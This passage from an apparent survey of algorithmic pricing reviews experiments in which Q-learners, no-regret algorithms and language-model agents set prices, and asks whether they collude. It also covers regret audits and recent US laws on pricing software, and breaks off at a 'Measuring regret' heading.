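Other results suggested that the firms had learned to collude. When the discount factor was only 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the profit index fell to 16%, close to the 12% that the grid of prices can produce by itself. Learners without memory, which can't punish, also priced almost competitively. After a small forced price cut, both firms cut their prices further, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. Calvano and colleagues also found that in about half of the sessions, each firm's strategy was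 a best response to the other's along the path of play.

### Sellers who take turns

Pricing software rarely updates at the same moment as a rival's, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each saw only the rival's current price. Their products were identical, so the firm with the lower price served the whole market. Production cost nothing, and the monopoly price was 0.5.

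In 667 of 1,000 runs with seven possible prices from 0 to 1, the firms reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, they charged the monopoly price of 0.5. When one firm in those 241 runs was forced to cut its price, prices spiralled downward and the firm lost more than it had gained from the cut. The price then jumped back to 0.5.

With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Most produced Edgeworth cycles in which the same firm always raised its price first, which lowered its own profits and helped its rival. Firms in Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium cycles randomize over who raises its price first, but Q-learners can't because they always take the action with the highest value. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark.

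Klein's test of equilibrium was strict because it compared each firm's strategy with the best possible plan against its rival, including plans that cut prices repeatedly. The learners with seven prices also had a good chance to discover such plans, since each had only 49 entries to learn and random exploration alone gave it about 370 tries per entry in a run of 500,000 rounds. With 25 prices, each learner had 625 entries and about 29 random tries per entry.

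### Misjudged price cuts

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared ordinary Q-learners, which update only their estimate for the price they charged, with learners that also calculate what every other price would have earned in that round and update those estimates too. When the learners cared only about current profit, ordinary updating could lead to prices close to the monopoly level, while updating every estimate led to competitive prices. Because these learners ignored future profit, the threat of rivals cutting prices later could not have kept prices high. The high prices came from the learners' failure to evaluate the prices they did not charge.

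In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated firms that buy, store and sell energy, and attributed the firms' high prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) similarly reports that Q-learners in Bertrand markets showed no collusion when they explored enough.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that firms can get stuck at a high price without any punishment. Suppose every entry in both firms' Q-tables starts at zero and profits are always positive. If both firms happen to charge the same high price in every round of exploration, that price ends up with a positive value and all others stay at zero. Once exploration stops, the firms charge that price forever because they have never learned that undercutting is more profitable. The same proof works for the competitive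 price, so luck during exploration determines where the firms get stuck. The exact path in the proof becomes extremely unlikely as exploration gets longer, and the proof doesn't show how often firms get stuck.

Calvano and colleagues' learners did try cutting prices. Random exploration alone updated each entry in their Q-tables about 20 times, which reduced the weight of its initial value to 3%. But half of those updates came in the first 58,000 rounds, when the rival was still choosing at random at least 79% of the time. A learner that cuts its price against such a rival learns little about what would happen against one that has settled at 1.78.

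Q-learning agents can also easily miss the gain from undercutting because it is small compared with the values they estimate. If both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 per round, and a well-chosen price cut adds about 0.03 to the undercutting firm's profit in that round. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying at 1.78 is worth about 6.4, so an error of half a percent in a Q-table entry is enough to hide the immediate gain.

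### Errors that move together

In 2023 Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explained why two learners' pricing errors can favour high prices, rather than being equally likely to go either way, even if neither learner remembers anything. Both learn from the same rounds, so their errors become correlated, which they call spontaneous coupling.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section can illustrate this, with cooperation standing for a high price. Suppose two Q-learners have no memory, value only the current payoff, and have a learning rate of 0.15. Both have been cooperating, and they value cooperation at 2.00 and defection at 1.90. Learner A then happens to explore defection.

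| Round | A plays | B plays | A's values after the round (cooperate, defect) | B's values after the round (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | 2.00, 2.07 | 1.70, 1.90 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 2.00, 1.91 | 1.70, 1.77 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 1.70, 1.91 | 1.70, 1.95 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1.70, 1.77 | 1.70, 1.81 |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 1.70, 1.65 | 1.70, 1.69 |
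| 6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1.75, 1.65 | 1.75, 1.69 |

A's defection earns 3 in round 1, so A defects again. B earns nothing from cooperating and switches to defection. While both defect, each earns only 1, and their values for defection fall together. Their values for cooperation don't change in those rounds because neither is cooperating. By the end of round 5, both learners value defection less than cooperation, so they return to cooperation at the same time. Cooperating together earns each of them 2, which raises their values for cooperation.

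Both learners' estimates of the payoff from defecting are now too low. Defecting would earn 3 against a partner who cooperates, but the estimates mostly reflect rounds in which both defected. Neither learner has punished the other, since neither keeps a record of the other's actions.

This cooperation is fragile. If a learner's value for cooperation falls below 1, mutual defection will always look better, and the learner will return to cooperation only if both learners happen to try it at the same time. Frequent exploration also undermines cooperation because learners try defecting while their partners are cooperating. If the learners updated both values in every round, as in Asker and colleagues' simulations, defection would always earn 1 more than cooperation, and they would soon learn to defect. Hartline relates Q-learning without memory to the follow-the-leader rule, which does not guarantee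 low regret.

### Checking the punishment

Explanations that don't involve punishment can account for high prices, but Calvano and colleagues' learners did respond to price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained 1,024 pairs of learners in the same market for two million rounds each, froze their strategies and examined how they responded to price cuts. The average price index was 0.67. The equivalent index for profit was roughly 0.87, close to Calvano and colleagues' 85%.

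The forced price cut had the same effect as before. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. Andréa Epivent and Lambin had already reported such price wars after price rises. This result alone doesn't rule out collusion, because punishing every departure from an agreed price, including increases, can be part of an equilibrium, although it would be a strange strategy for a cartel.

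The recovery of prices was weak evidence too. Once both strategies are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually stay constant or cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 markets, all 225 starting points led to the same final pattern, so prices there would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found that 92% of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every state, and took this as a sign that cooperation was robust. But even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, although they needed 14 rounds on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

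A better test is whether the rival's response makes deviating unprofitable. If the rival's strategy is held fixed, a firm faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, and a computer can find the best plan. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one firm could have earned more. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

### Why a single cut loses and a longer plan gains

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also confirmed that a single price cut usually doesn't pay. The cut gained the firm 0.035 in profit in that round but cost it 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

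The difference arises because the firm in the forced-cut test returns to its learned strategy after one round, while a firm following the best plan would choose each later price knowing how the rival responds to every pair of prices. The learned strategy also responds to the unusual prices by charging less, so the firm takes part in the price war that makes its own cut unprofitable. If a rival stayed at 1.78 whatever happened, a firm that had also been charging 1.78 could raise its profit by only about 10% by undercutting it forever. To gain more, the firm would have to set prices to which the rival responds by charging more than 1.78.

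These results are harder to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that half of their sessions were in equilibrium and that firms gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. They concluded that even a very smart opponent could do little to exploit the trained algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation changed one price at a time while keeping the rest of the firm's strategy fixed. Calvano and colleagues' description supports this reading, since they mention solving linear equations, and the equations are linear only if the firm's later choices are fixed. Such a calculation, done only for the prices the firms reach, would miss a plan that needs several unusual prices in a row.

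Different training may explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs of agents until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done. These pairs could still have gained 10.4% on average, which is a smaller gain but comes from a very small sample.

In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel had already shown that strategies which are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same price war and recovery. A proper test therefore has to check every possible deviation, which they did for markets with two prices.

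### How much of the original evidence holds up

Calvano and colleagues' best evidence for genuine collusion is still that high prices nearly vanish when firms lose their memory or stop caring about the future. It is not obvious why this would happen if high prices came only from poor exploration.

But removing memory also makes exploration more thorough. A learner without memory has 15 Q-values to estimate instead of 3,375. On the same exploration schedule, it tries each one at random about 17,000 times, compared with about 20 times for a learner with memory. Its competitive prices may therefore result from better learning as much as from its inability to punish.

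Patience should also have the side effect of making profitable price cuts harder for learners to find, even if nobody punishes the cuts. When future profits count for nothing, the value of charging 1.78 is 0.32, and a gain of 0.03 from undercutting raises it by about 9%. At a discount factor of 0.95, the value is 6.4, and the same gain raises it by only about 0.5%.

Both explanations are also compatible with prices falling further after a small cut. Away from the prices where a pair has settled, the learned strategies mostly set fairly competitive prices, so any disturbance tends to lower prices before they recover. Calvano and colleagues also report that harsher responses went with higher profits across their settings (a correlation of 0.76), but firms that settle on higher prices also have more room to cut them.

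Despite this evidence, Q-learners may still be able to learn to punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built tables by hand that punish price cuts and then forgive them, so a table of this size can hold such a strategy. Klein's learners with seven prices probably did learn one, since so many of their runs passed a test that allowed for every possible plan. They had far more practice per table entry than learners with 15 prices and a memory of both firms' prices.

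### More firms and more prices

Calvano and colleagues varied the market in many ways without changing the exploration schedule.

| Market | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Identical products | over 77% |
| Random changes in demand, smaller and larger | 80% and 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

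Adding a fourth firm expands each firm's Q-table to more than 750,000 entries, so the drop in profits partly reflects poorer learning. With three firms, more exploration raised the index to nearly 75%. Random entry disrupted collusion the most. Firms responded only mildly to price cuts in those markets, and a sizeable share of the cuts were profitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that finer price grids had a much larger effect. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The result with 100 prices corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37, well below the 0.70 that Calvano and colleagues found with the same number of prices. The most likely reason for the gap is training time. With 100 prices, each agent's table has a million entries, and each pair of agents trained for only two million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues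 waited for strategies to stabilize.

The remaining markup on the finest grids may not reflect any coordination. The agents had probably learned little more than how to respond to a rival that was still exploring. Against a rival that picks prices at random from this range, the most profitable price is about 1.58, a price index of 0.23, and all the pairs on the finest grids ended up very close to that level.

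### Re-matching

An agent that had learned a general strategy for punishing price cuts should be able to use it against a new rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing agents from separate training runs, with learning switched off. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and it fell just as far when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found that re-matched agents choosing among 20 prices returned to Nash prices on average. In their simulations, collusion carried over better to new settings when each agent could see only its own last price, which suggests that agents that could see more had adapted too closely to the details of one rival's behaviour.

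Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and let them keep learning, but without exploring. The agents' profit index fell from 85% to about 20% and then climbed again. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before. Separating a pair therefore lowers prices, but prices may rise again if the algorithms continue to learn.

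With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' learners needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits 100 rounds away count for less than 1% of today's. Firms could avoid the wait by training their algorithms offline, but the re-matching experiments suggest that most of the coordination would be lost at first when an algorithm met a new rival.

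### Deep reinforcement learning

Neural networks can learn faster than tables because experience with one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested soft actor-critic, a method in which one network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them. The method also encourages exploration, especially where the best price is uncertain. The firms could choose any price in roughly the same range as before.

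After 50,000 rounds, or a little under six years if firms set prices hourly, the average profit index was about 30%. Individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%. These profits are above the Nash level but not especially high, since firms that chose prices at random would reach 40%. With three firms, the average was about 25%.

In 36% of Frick's tests, a one-round price cut was unprofitable. When it was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The 36% is hard to interpret as a measure of punishment, because the figure was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level and a firm had little to gain from undercutting. How prices moved after a cut is more informative. In the run that Frick examines most closely, prices recovered after a small cut but settled near the Nash level after a large one. Most of the Q-learners in Lopes de Moraes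 and De Losso's study returned to the same prices whatever happened. However, Frick didn't compute the best possible plan against each rival. Of the single cuts that were unprofitable, 17% became profitable when the firm repeated them for five rounds, although the gains were again tiny.

Other deep learning methods gave very different results. Frick reports that proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method, reached profit indices above 80% in about 5,000 rounds. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so the rival could have undercut it without being punished. Yet when Shidi Deng, Maximilian Schiffer and Martin Bichler compared several methods in 2024, deep learners colluded less than Q-learners, and proximal policy optimization was among the least prone to high prices. Results for one algorithm are therefore a poor guide to another. There is also no sign that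 firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and Klein presents it only as a proof of concept.

### Which theory fits?

Repeated-game equilibrium fits Klein's simplest market well. It doesn't fit the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined, because in nearly all of them at least one firm could profit by deviating. Those pairs are closer to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs match what they observe but may be wrong about what they never try. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest this interpretation but don't prove it. Each firm's estimates are about right for the prices it keeps charging, but its estimates for price cuts date from when its rival behaved differently, and it no longer tests them.

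But self-confirming equilibrium allows nearly as wide a range of prices as the folk theorem. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm that expects a long price war after any cut has good reason to stay at almost any price between 1.473 and 1.925. Self-confirming equilibrium can explain why firms stay at 1.78, but not why they reached 1.78 instead of 1.50. The price they reach depends on how their estimates developed during training. Banchio and Mantegazza's coupling is the best explanation so far of why training favours high prices, but they derived it for learners without memory, and nobody has yet proved that it drives the results in Calvano and colleagues' market.

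Renewed exploration also suggests that untested beliefs are only part of the explanation. If they alone kept prices high, prices should fall when both firms explore again. But when Calvano and colleagues switched exploration back on for their re-matched pairs, profits returned to their original level. A firm that experiments alone against a rival whose strategy is fixed can discover that undercutting is profitable. When both firms experiment at once, each is learning about a rival that keeps changing, and they can repeat their earlier mistakes.

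## Do no-regret pricing algorithms keep prices competitive?

Q-learning has no performance guarantee when its rivals are also learning, whereas no-regret algorithms have one against any rival. An obvious remedy for high algorithmic prices is therefore to have sellers use no-regret algorithms. Whether this works depends on which kind of regret the algorithms minimize and on what the other seller does.

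### A market with ten prices

Two sellers offer identical products and can charge any whole number from 1 to 10. Production costs nothing. Each round, one buyer willing to pay up to 10 buys one unit from the cheaper seller, or half a unit from each if their prices are equal. A monopolist would earn 10 a round. If both sellers charge 2, each earns 1. Undercutting to 1 would also earn 1, and charging more would earn nothing, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

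In a correlated equilibrium of this game, neither seller ever charges more than 2. If the highest price either seller used were 5, a seller charging 5 would make a sale only when its rival also charged 5, and would then average 2.5. Charging 4 in those rounds would have earned 4, so the two sellers can never both charge 5. But then a seller charging 5 never sells anything, although a price of 1 would have earned at least 0.5. So neither seller charges 5, and the same reasoning rules out every price above 2. Neither seller can average more than 1, which is one step of the price grid.

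Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that two sellers with equal costs earn profits of at most one step of the price grid in any correlated equilibrium, as long as demand never rises with price. Time-average play between no-swap-regret learners approaches the set of correlated equilibria, so competition between two such learners drives their profits down to this limit.

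Learners with no external regret can earn far more. Suppose both sellers charge the same price in every round, repeating the sequence 4, 4, 4, 7, 10, 10. Each earns an average of 3.25 a round. The table shows what a seller would have averaged by charging one price throughout while the other kept to the sequence.

| Fixed price | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
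| Average profit | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 1.67 |

No fixed price would have averaged more than 3.25, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a seller who replaced every 4 with 3, every 7 with 6 and every 10 with 9 would have averaged 5.50.

Maiti and colleagues show that equilibria of this type exist for every demand curve that doesn't rise with price. In their calculations, the most profitable one gives each of two sellers about $1/e$, or 37%, of the monopoly profit. Profits fall quickly as more sellers compete. With finely spaced prices and buyers who are all willing to pay up to the same price, the most that $n$ sellers can earn together works out at $n e^{1-n}$ of the monopoly profit: 74% for two sellers, 41% for three, 20% for four and 9% for five.

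The guarantee permits these equilibria, but ordinary algorithms may never reach them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, proves that two mean-based no-regret learners, such as sellers using exponential weights, end up at competitive prices in a market where the lower-priced seller gets every customer. Such learners rarely charge a price that would have earned clearly less so far than another price. If the highest possible price is 10, some lower price would always have earned more, whatever the rival charged, so both sellers all but stop charging 10. Once 10 is a negligible share of past prices, the same reasoning applies to 9, and so on down. The proof doesn't necessarily extend to markets where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers.

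### Ten million rounds

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard algorithms in a winner-takes-all market. They paired each algorithm with every other and with a copy of itself, which made 28 markets. They ran each market ten times for ten million rounds. Sellers chose from 21 prices between a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36. Because the prices are so widely spaced, the three lowest, up to 0.126, are all Nash equilibria.

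Three of the algorithms learned only from their own profits: Exp3, UCB (upper confidence bound), and a bandit version of Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret construction. Three others also used the rival's price, which gave them full information: follow the regularized leader, regret matching, and a version of fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight. The seventh was proximal policy optimization, the policy-gradient method from the previous section.

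Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. The exception was proximal policy optimization against the fictitious player, where the price settled 46% of the way from cost to the ceiling. Neither algorithm has a no-regret guarantee. Proximal policy optimization optimizes long-run profit, so it may have learned to steer a rival whose responses were easy to predict.

UCB did worst. Two copies of it ended 93% of the way to the ceiling. UCB gives each price $a$ a score and charges the price with the highest score:

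$$\hat\mu_a + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the average profit from price $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the seller has tried it, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the seller favours prices it has rarely tried. Suppose two copies of this rule, in the market with ten prices, first try every price once in the same order. They tie every time and split the sale equally, so each records a profit of 5 for a price of 10 and 4.5 for a price of 9. Both then charge 10. Because the rule has no randomness and their records are identical, they keep making the same choices. Charging 9 against a rival at 10 would earn 9, but neither seller discovers this because they always charge 9 at the same time. Karsten Hansen and colleagues described this problem in 2021.

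The two copies of UCB in Bichler and colleagues' simulations probably drifted slightly apart, since perfect lockstep would have taken the price to the ceiling. Even so, either copy could have raised its profit by nearly 90% by undercutting the other. UCB's guarantee doesn't cover this situation, because it requires the profits from each price to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Prices ended a quarter of the way to the ceiling when UCB faced proximal policy optimization, and became competitive when it faced the other five algorithms, which behave differently enough to break the symmetry.

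Even where prices became competitive, it often took a very long time. The second and third rows of this table give medians, and the last column assumes one price change an hour.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices stayed competitive | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Both use full information | 10,000 at most | 14 months |
| One uses full information | 50,000 | 6 years |
| Neither uses full information | 640,000 | 73 years |
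| Two bandit no-swap-regret learners | about 4 million | 460 years |

A bandit learner has to detect small differences in profit between prices while its rival is still experimenting. If both sellers are one step above the competitive prices, a seller gains only 2.5% of the monopoly profit by undercutting. Standard bandit algorithms also treat prices as unrelated options. But a seller who serves the whole market at 0.20 would have served it at 0.19 too, and one who sells nothing at 0.20 would have sold nothing at 0.25. Bichler and colleagues point out that a learner could use these relationships to infer what many untried prices would have earned.

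### A rival that plans ahead

The competitive results require both sellers to be learners. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask what happens if seller A adopts a no-regret algorithm and seller B then looks for a profitable way to play against it.

In the market with ten prices, suppose B ignores A and draws its price at random each round: 4 half the time, 7 a sixth of the time and 10 a third of the time. These are the same proportions as in the six-round sequence, so the table of fixed prices also gives A's profits here. A can average 3 by charging 3, 4, 6 or 9. If B charges 10 slightly more often and 4 slightly less, 9 becomes A's best price, and A's algorithm learns to charge it. A then sells only when B charges 10 and averages about 3. B sells whenever it charges 4 or 7 and averages about 3.17. The buyer pays about 6.17 on average, compared with at most 2 when both sellers are no-swap-regret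 learners.

B gives up a third of the sales to make a high price worthwhile for A, so A no longer undercuts B's prices of 4 and 7. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated that, for up to 200 possible prices, B's best mixture raises the average price to about $2/e$, or 74%, of the monopoly price, and the sellers split the proceeds almost equally.

B doesn't need to find the best mixture. If it picks each of the ten prices equally often, A learns to charge 5, and on average B earns 1.25, A earns 2.75 and the buyer pays 4. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay at a substantial fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the price grid, whenever B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

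They also prove that A must share in the gains. Set the monopoly profit to 1 and suppose B averages $c$. B must have charged at least $c/2$ in at least a share $c/2$ of the rounds, or it couldn't have earned that much. By always charging $c/2$, A would have won or tied all of those rounds and averaged at least

$$\frac12\cdot\frac c2\cdot\frac c2=\frac{c^2}{8}.$$

A has no external regret, so it earns at least this much in the long run.

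If A's algorithm also has no swap regret and B uses its best mixture, neither seller can gain by switching algorithms, except by amounts that vanish over time. B's prices don't depend on what A does, so A can do no better than learn its best response to them. B's best mixture already earns its Stackelberg value, which is the most B can average against a no-swap-regret learner (see the section on regret).

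This challenges a common view of collusion. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, hold that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, and that high prices without such a scheme result from a failure to optimize. Here both sellers are optimizing and neither has programmed a threat. But A's learning has an effect like punishment. When A charges 9, B could earn 8 in the next round by charging 8. If B kept doing so, A would learn to undercut it, and B would lose in the long run.

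Hartline accepts that a seller can raise prices by leading in this way, but questions whether to call it collusion. From the outside, such a leader looks the same as an ignorant seller who charges too much, and the follower is competing by best-responding. He therefore judges each seller separately, calling it competitive if its swap regret vanishes. By this definition A is competitive and B isn't, since B would have earned 8 a round against A's recorded prices by always charging 8. The high prices come from B's failure to compete and don't require an agreement between the sellers.

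### Which algorithm would a firm choose?

Suppose each seller in the market with ten prices chooses between a no-swap-regret algorithm and B's random mixture. Each cell lists the row seller's long-run profit first.

| | No-swap-regret | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **No-swap-regret** | at most 1, at most 1 | 3.00, 3.17 |
| **Mixture** | 3.17, 3.00 | 2.54, 2.54 |

Each seller wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the hawk-dove game. If both learned, prices would stay low, but either seller could triple its profit by switching to the mixture. In both equilibria where neither seller randomizes this choice, one uses the mixture, the other learns, and the buyer pays a high price.

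Maiti and colleagues prove that in a market of three or more sellers with equal costs, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to limit every seller's profit to one step of the price grid. Another seller who tries to lead prices upward gains nothing, because the two learners undercut each other. With only two sellers, one no-swap-regret learner isn't always enough, even if the other seller has no external regret.

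When costs differ, a low-cost seller may also prefer to learn slowly. Maiti and colleagues simulated no-swap-regret learners in a market where one seller had no costs and the other's cost equalled the highest possible price, so the high-cost seller could never make a profit. The low-cost seller could have charged nearly the maximum, but its most common price was only about 80% of it. A likely reason is that the high-cost seller learned to avoid prices at which it sold at a loss but had no reason to prefer one price to another when it would sell nothing at either, so some of its prices stayed low enough to hold down its rival's. The low-cost seller's most common price fell when it learned faster and rose when the high-cost seller did.

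In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) study the choice of algorithm with a wider set of options. They trained many pricing policies using Q-learning, UCB and language models, and sorted them by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent that best-responded to it. In their model, a firm chooses a type of trained policy and a rule for updating it in the market. They simulated matches between these choices over limited horizons and looked for Nash equilibria in the resulting table of profits.

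When costs were equal, each of the three methods had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices, so firms could rationally choose strategies that led to those prices. Collusion among Q-learners weakened when matches were shorter or when the learners started with low estimates of future profit, and largely disappeared when costs differed. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion persisted when costs differed, but they had given both firms the same algorithm instead of letting each choose. An equilibrium in such a table only rules out gains from switching to other strategies in the table, so a firm might still gain by switching to one that Luo and colleagues didn't include.

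Whether a seller gains by switching from UCB to a no-regret algorithm depends on its time horizon. Trained UCB policies colluded with their partners, but opponents that best-responded could often exploit them. In the round robin, two UCB sellers earned about 121 a round each, out of a monopoly profit of 260. If one of them had used Exp3 or regret matching instead, both would eventually have earned 13 or less. One no-regret seller is therefore enough to bring down this kind of high price, but it earns less in the long run than if it had kept using UCB. It gains from switching only if the early profits from undercutting a slow rival matter more than the later losses.

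### Auditing sellers for regret

If firms won't choose competitive algorithms on their own, regulators could require them. In 2024, Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed that regulators test sellers for swap regret using market data, without inspecting any code. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, this line of work shows that prices become competitive on average when both sellers pass the test, in a more general model than winner-takes-all.

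The auditor groups the rounds by the price the seller charged and estimates what every other price would have earned in them. The estimates come from the seller's own experiments, weighted as in Exp3. Because the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, it repeats the calculation for every possible cost and keeps the lowest regret. The test passes sellers whose regret is at most a target $r$ and fails those whose regret exceeds $2r$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, after a number of rounds of the order of

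$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\, r}\right)^2 \ln\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar p$ is the highest price and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price. Halving the target quadruples the data required. With 15 prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, a target of 1% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, the expression comes to about $10^{11}$. The theorem leaves out a constant factor and covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far fewer rounds. But the bound does not show that a regulator could collect enough data in a reasonable time.

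Sellers can pass the audit while charging more than the competitive price if the auditor doesn't know their costs. Suppose both sellers in the market with ten prices always charge 5. Their true cost is zero, so each earns 2.5 on average and would have earned 4 by charging 4. If their cost were 3, however, each would earn 1 on average by staying at 5 and the same by undercutting to 4. The auditor finds no regret at that cost and passes both. Hartline reports that simulated Q-learners have passed the audit in this way, by settling on prices that would be competitive if their costs were higher.

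Varying prices are harder to justify by assuming a particular cost. For the six-round sequence of 4s, 7s and 10s, swap regret is at least 0.75 a round whatever single cost is assumed. An auditor could also use invoices or accounts to narrow the range of plausible costs, although Hartline aims to rely on market data alone.

Testing for external regret would be simpler, but the six-round sequence would pass that test. A leader could also manipulate sellers who pass it, possibly at consumers' expense. The stricter test has to cover every large seller, because A would pass it even while B keeps prices high.

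### What the law covers

US antitrust law generally prohibits collusion only when competitors have made an agreement. Two sellers who each install UCB without consulting the other could drift to the ceiling without any agreement. Legislators have begun to restrict pricing software directly. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) warn that banning all implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also ban good learning.

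The argument concerns learners with no swap regret. If such a learner earns more than any fixed action would have, its choices must track its opponent's, so it has obtained valuable information from the history of play. Hartline and colleagues use the following payoffs to show that a learner can't always avoid this.

| | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1/2 | −1 |
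| **Action 2** | −1 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose state 1 lasts for 500 rounds and state 2 for the next 500. A learner with no swap regret has to play action 1 throughout the first half, earning 250, because the state might never change. In the second half it can play action 1 at most 250 times, because any more would lose more than the 250 it had earned, and replacing action 1 with action 3 everywhere would have been better. It can't play action 3 in the second half, since action 2 would have earned more in those rounds. It therefore plays action 2 at least 250 times and finishes with at least 250 in total, while the best fixed action would have earned 0.

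In the full theorem, a second learner replaces the changing state. The result covers opponents that shift gradually towards better actions, including exponential weights and its no-swap-regret version. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the games in the proof may not be typical, but consider them enough to rule out a blanket ban. In a winner-takes-all market with equal costs, the conflict is minor because two no-swap-regret sellers earn at most one grid step each, so the information can't be worth more than that. The argument matters more in markets where good pricing depends on following changes in rivals' behaviour.

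Recent laws in California and New York restrict only some uses of pricing algorithms, though Hartline and colleagues describe them as complete bans on algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. New York's law, in force since December 2025, targets software that collects data from several residential landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms to them.

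Neither law stops a shop from running its own no-regret algorithm on its own sales. Both may also fail to cover two shops that buy identical UCB software, because UCB uses no competitor data and the shops need no agreement. Hartline and colleagues would instead have regulators test how algorithms behave in the market, protect sellers who pass the test from liability, and look more closely at vendors that supply several competitors.

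## Do language-model agents learn like any of these models?

Unlike the learners discussed so far, language-model agents have no learning rule that someone wrote down as a formula. Their weights usually stay fixed while they play, so they adapt only by reading text that contains the rules, the history so far and any notes they have left for themselves. Their goal is described in a prompt instead of defined by a payoff function. They also start with whatever they learned about markets and game theory from their training text.

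Language models' prior knowledge affects their play from the first round. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026), four small models set prices in simulated markets, with each model running 220 firms. Claude Haiku 4.5 always opened at 2.50 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 3.00, whereas the Q-learners in earlier sections opened at random. The prompt didn't mention coordination or undercutting, yet for three of the four models, the agents' notes mentioned collusion in 21% to 34% of rounds.

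### What the learning rule is

According to Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent's learning rule depends on the prompt, the format of the history, the notes the agent keeps, the form of its answer and how often it has to decide, as well as on the model itself. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), for example, varied whether agents in a traffic game saw only their own past actions or everyone's, and whether they saw payoffs or regrets.

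In one sense, a language-model agent doesn't learn. If the model and the set-up never change, the same history always gives the same probabilities for the next choice, so the agent follows a single strategy for the whole repeated game, even if its choices change every round. Kang points out that this is true of any player with a fixed way of revising its beliefs. Researchers therefore compare a language model's choices with the choices that known learning rules would produce.

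### Measuring regret

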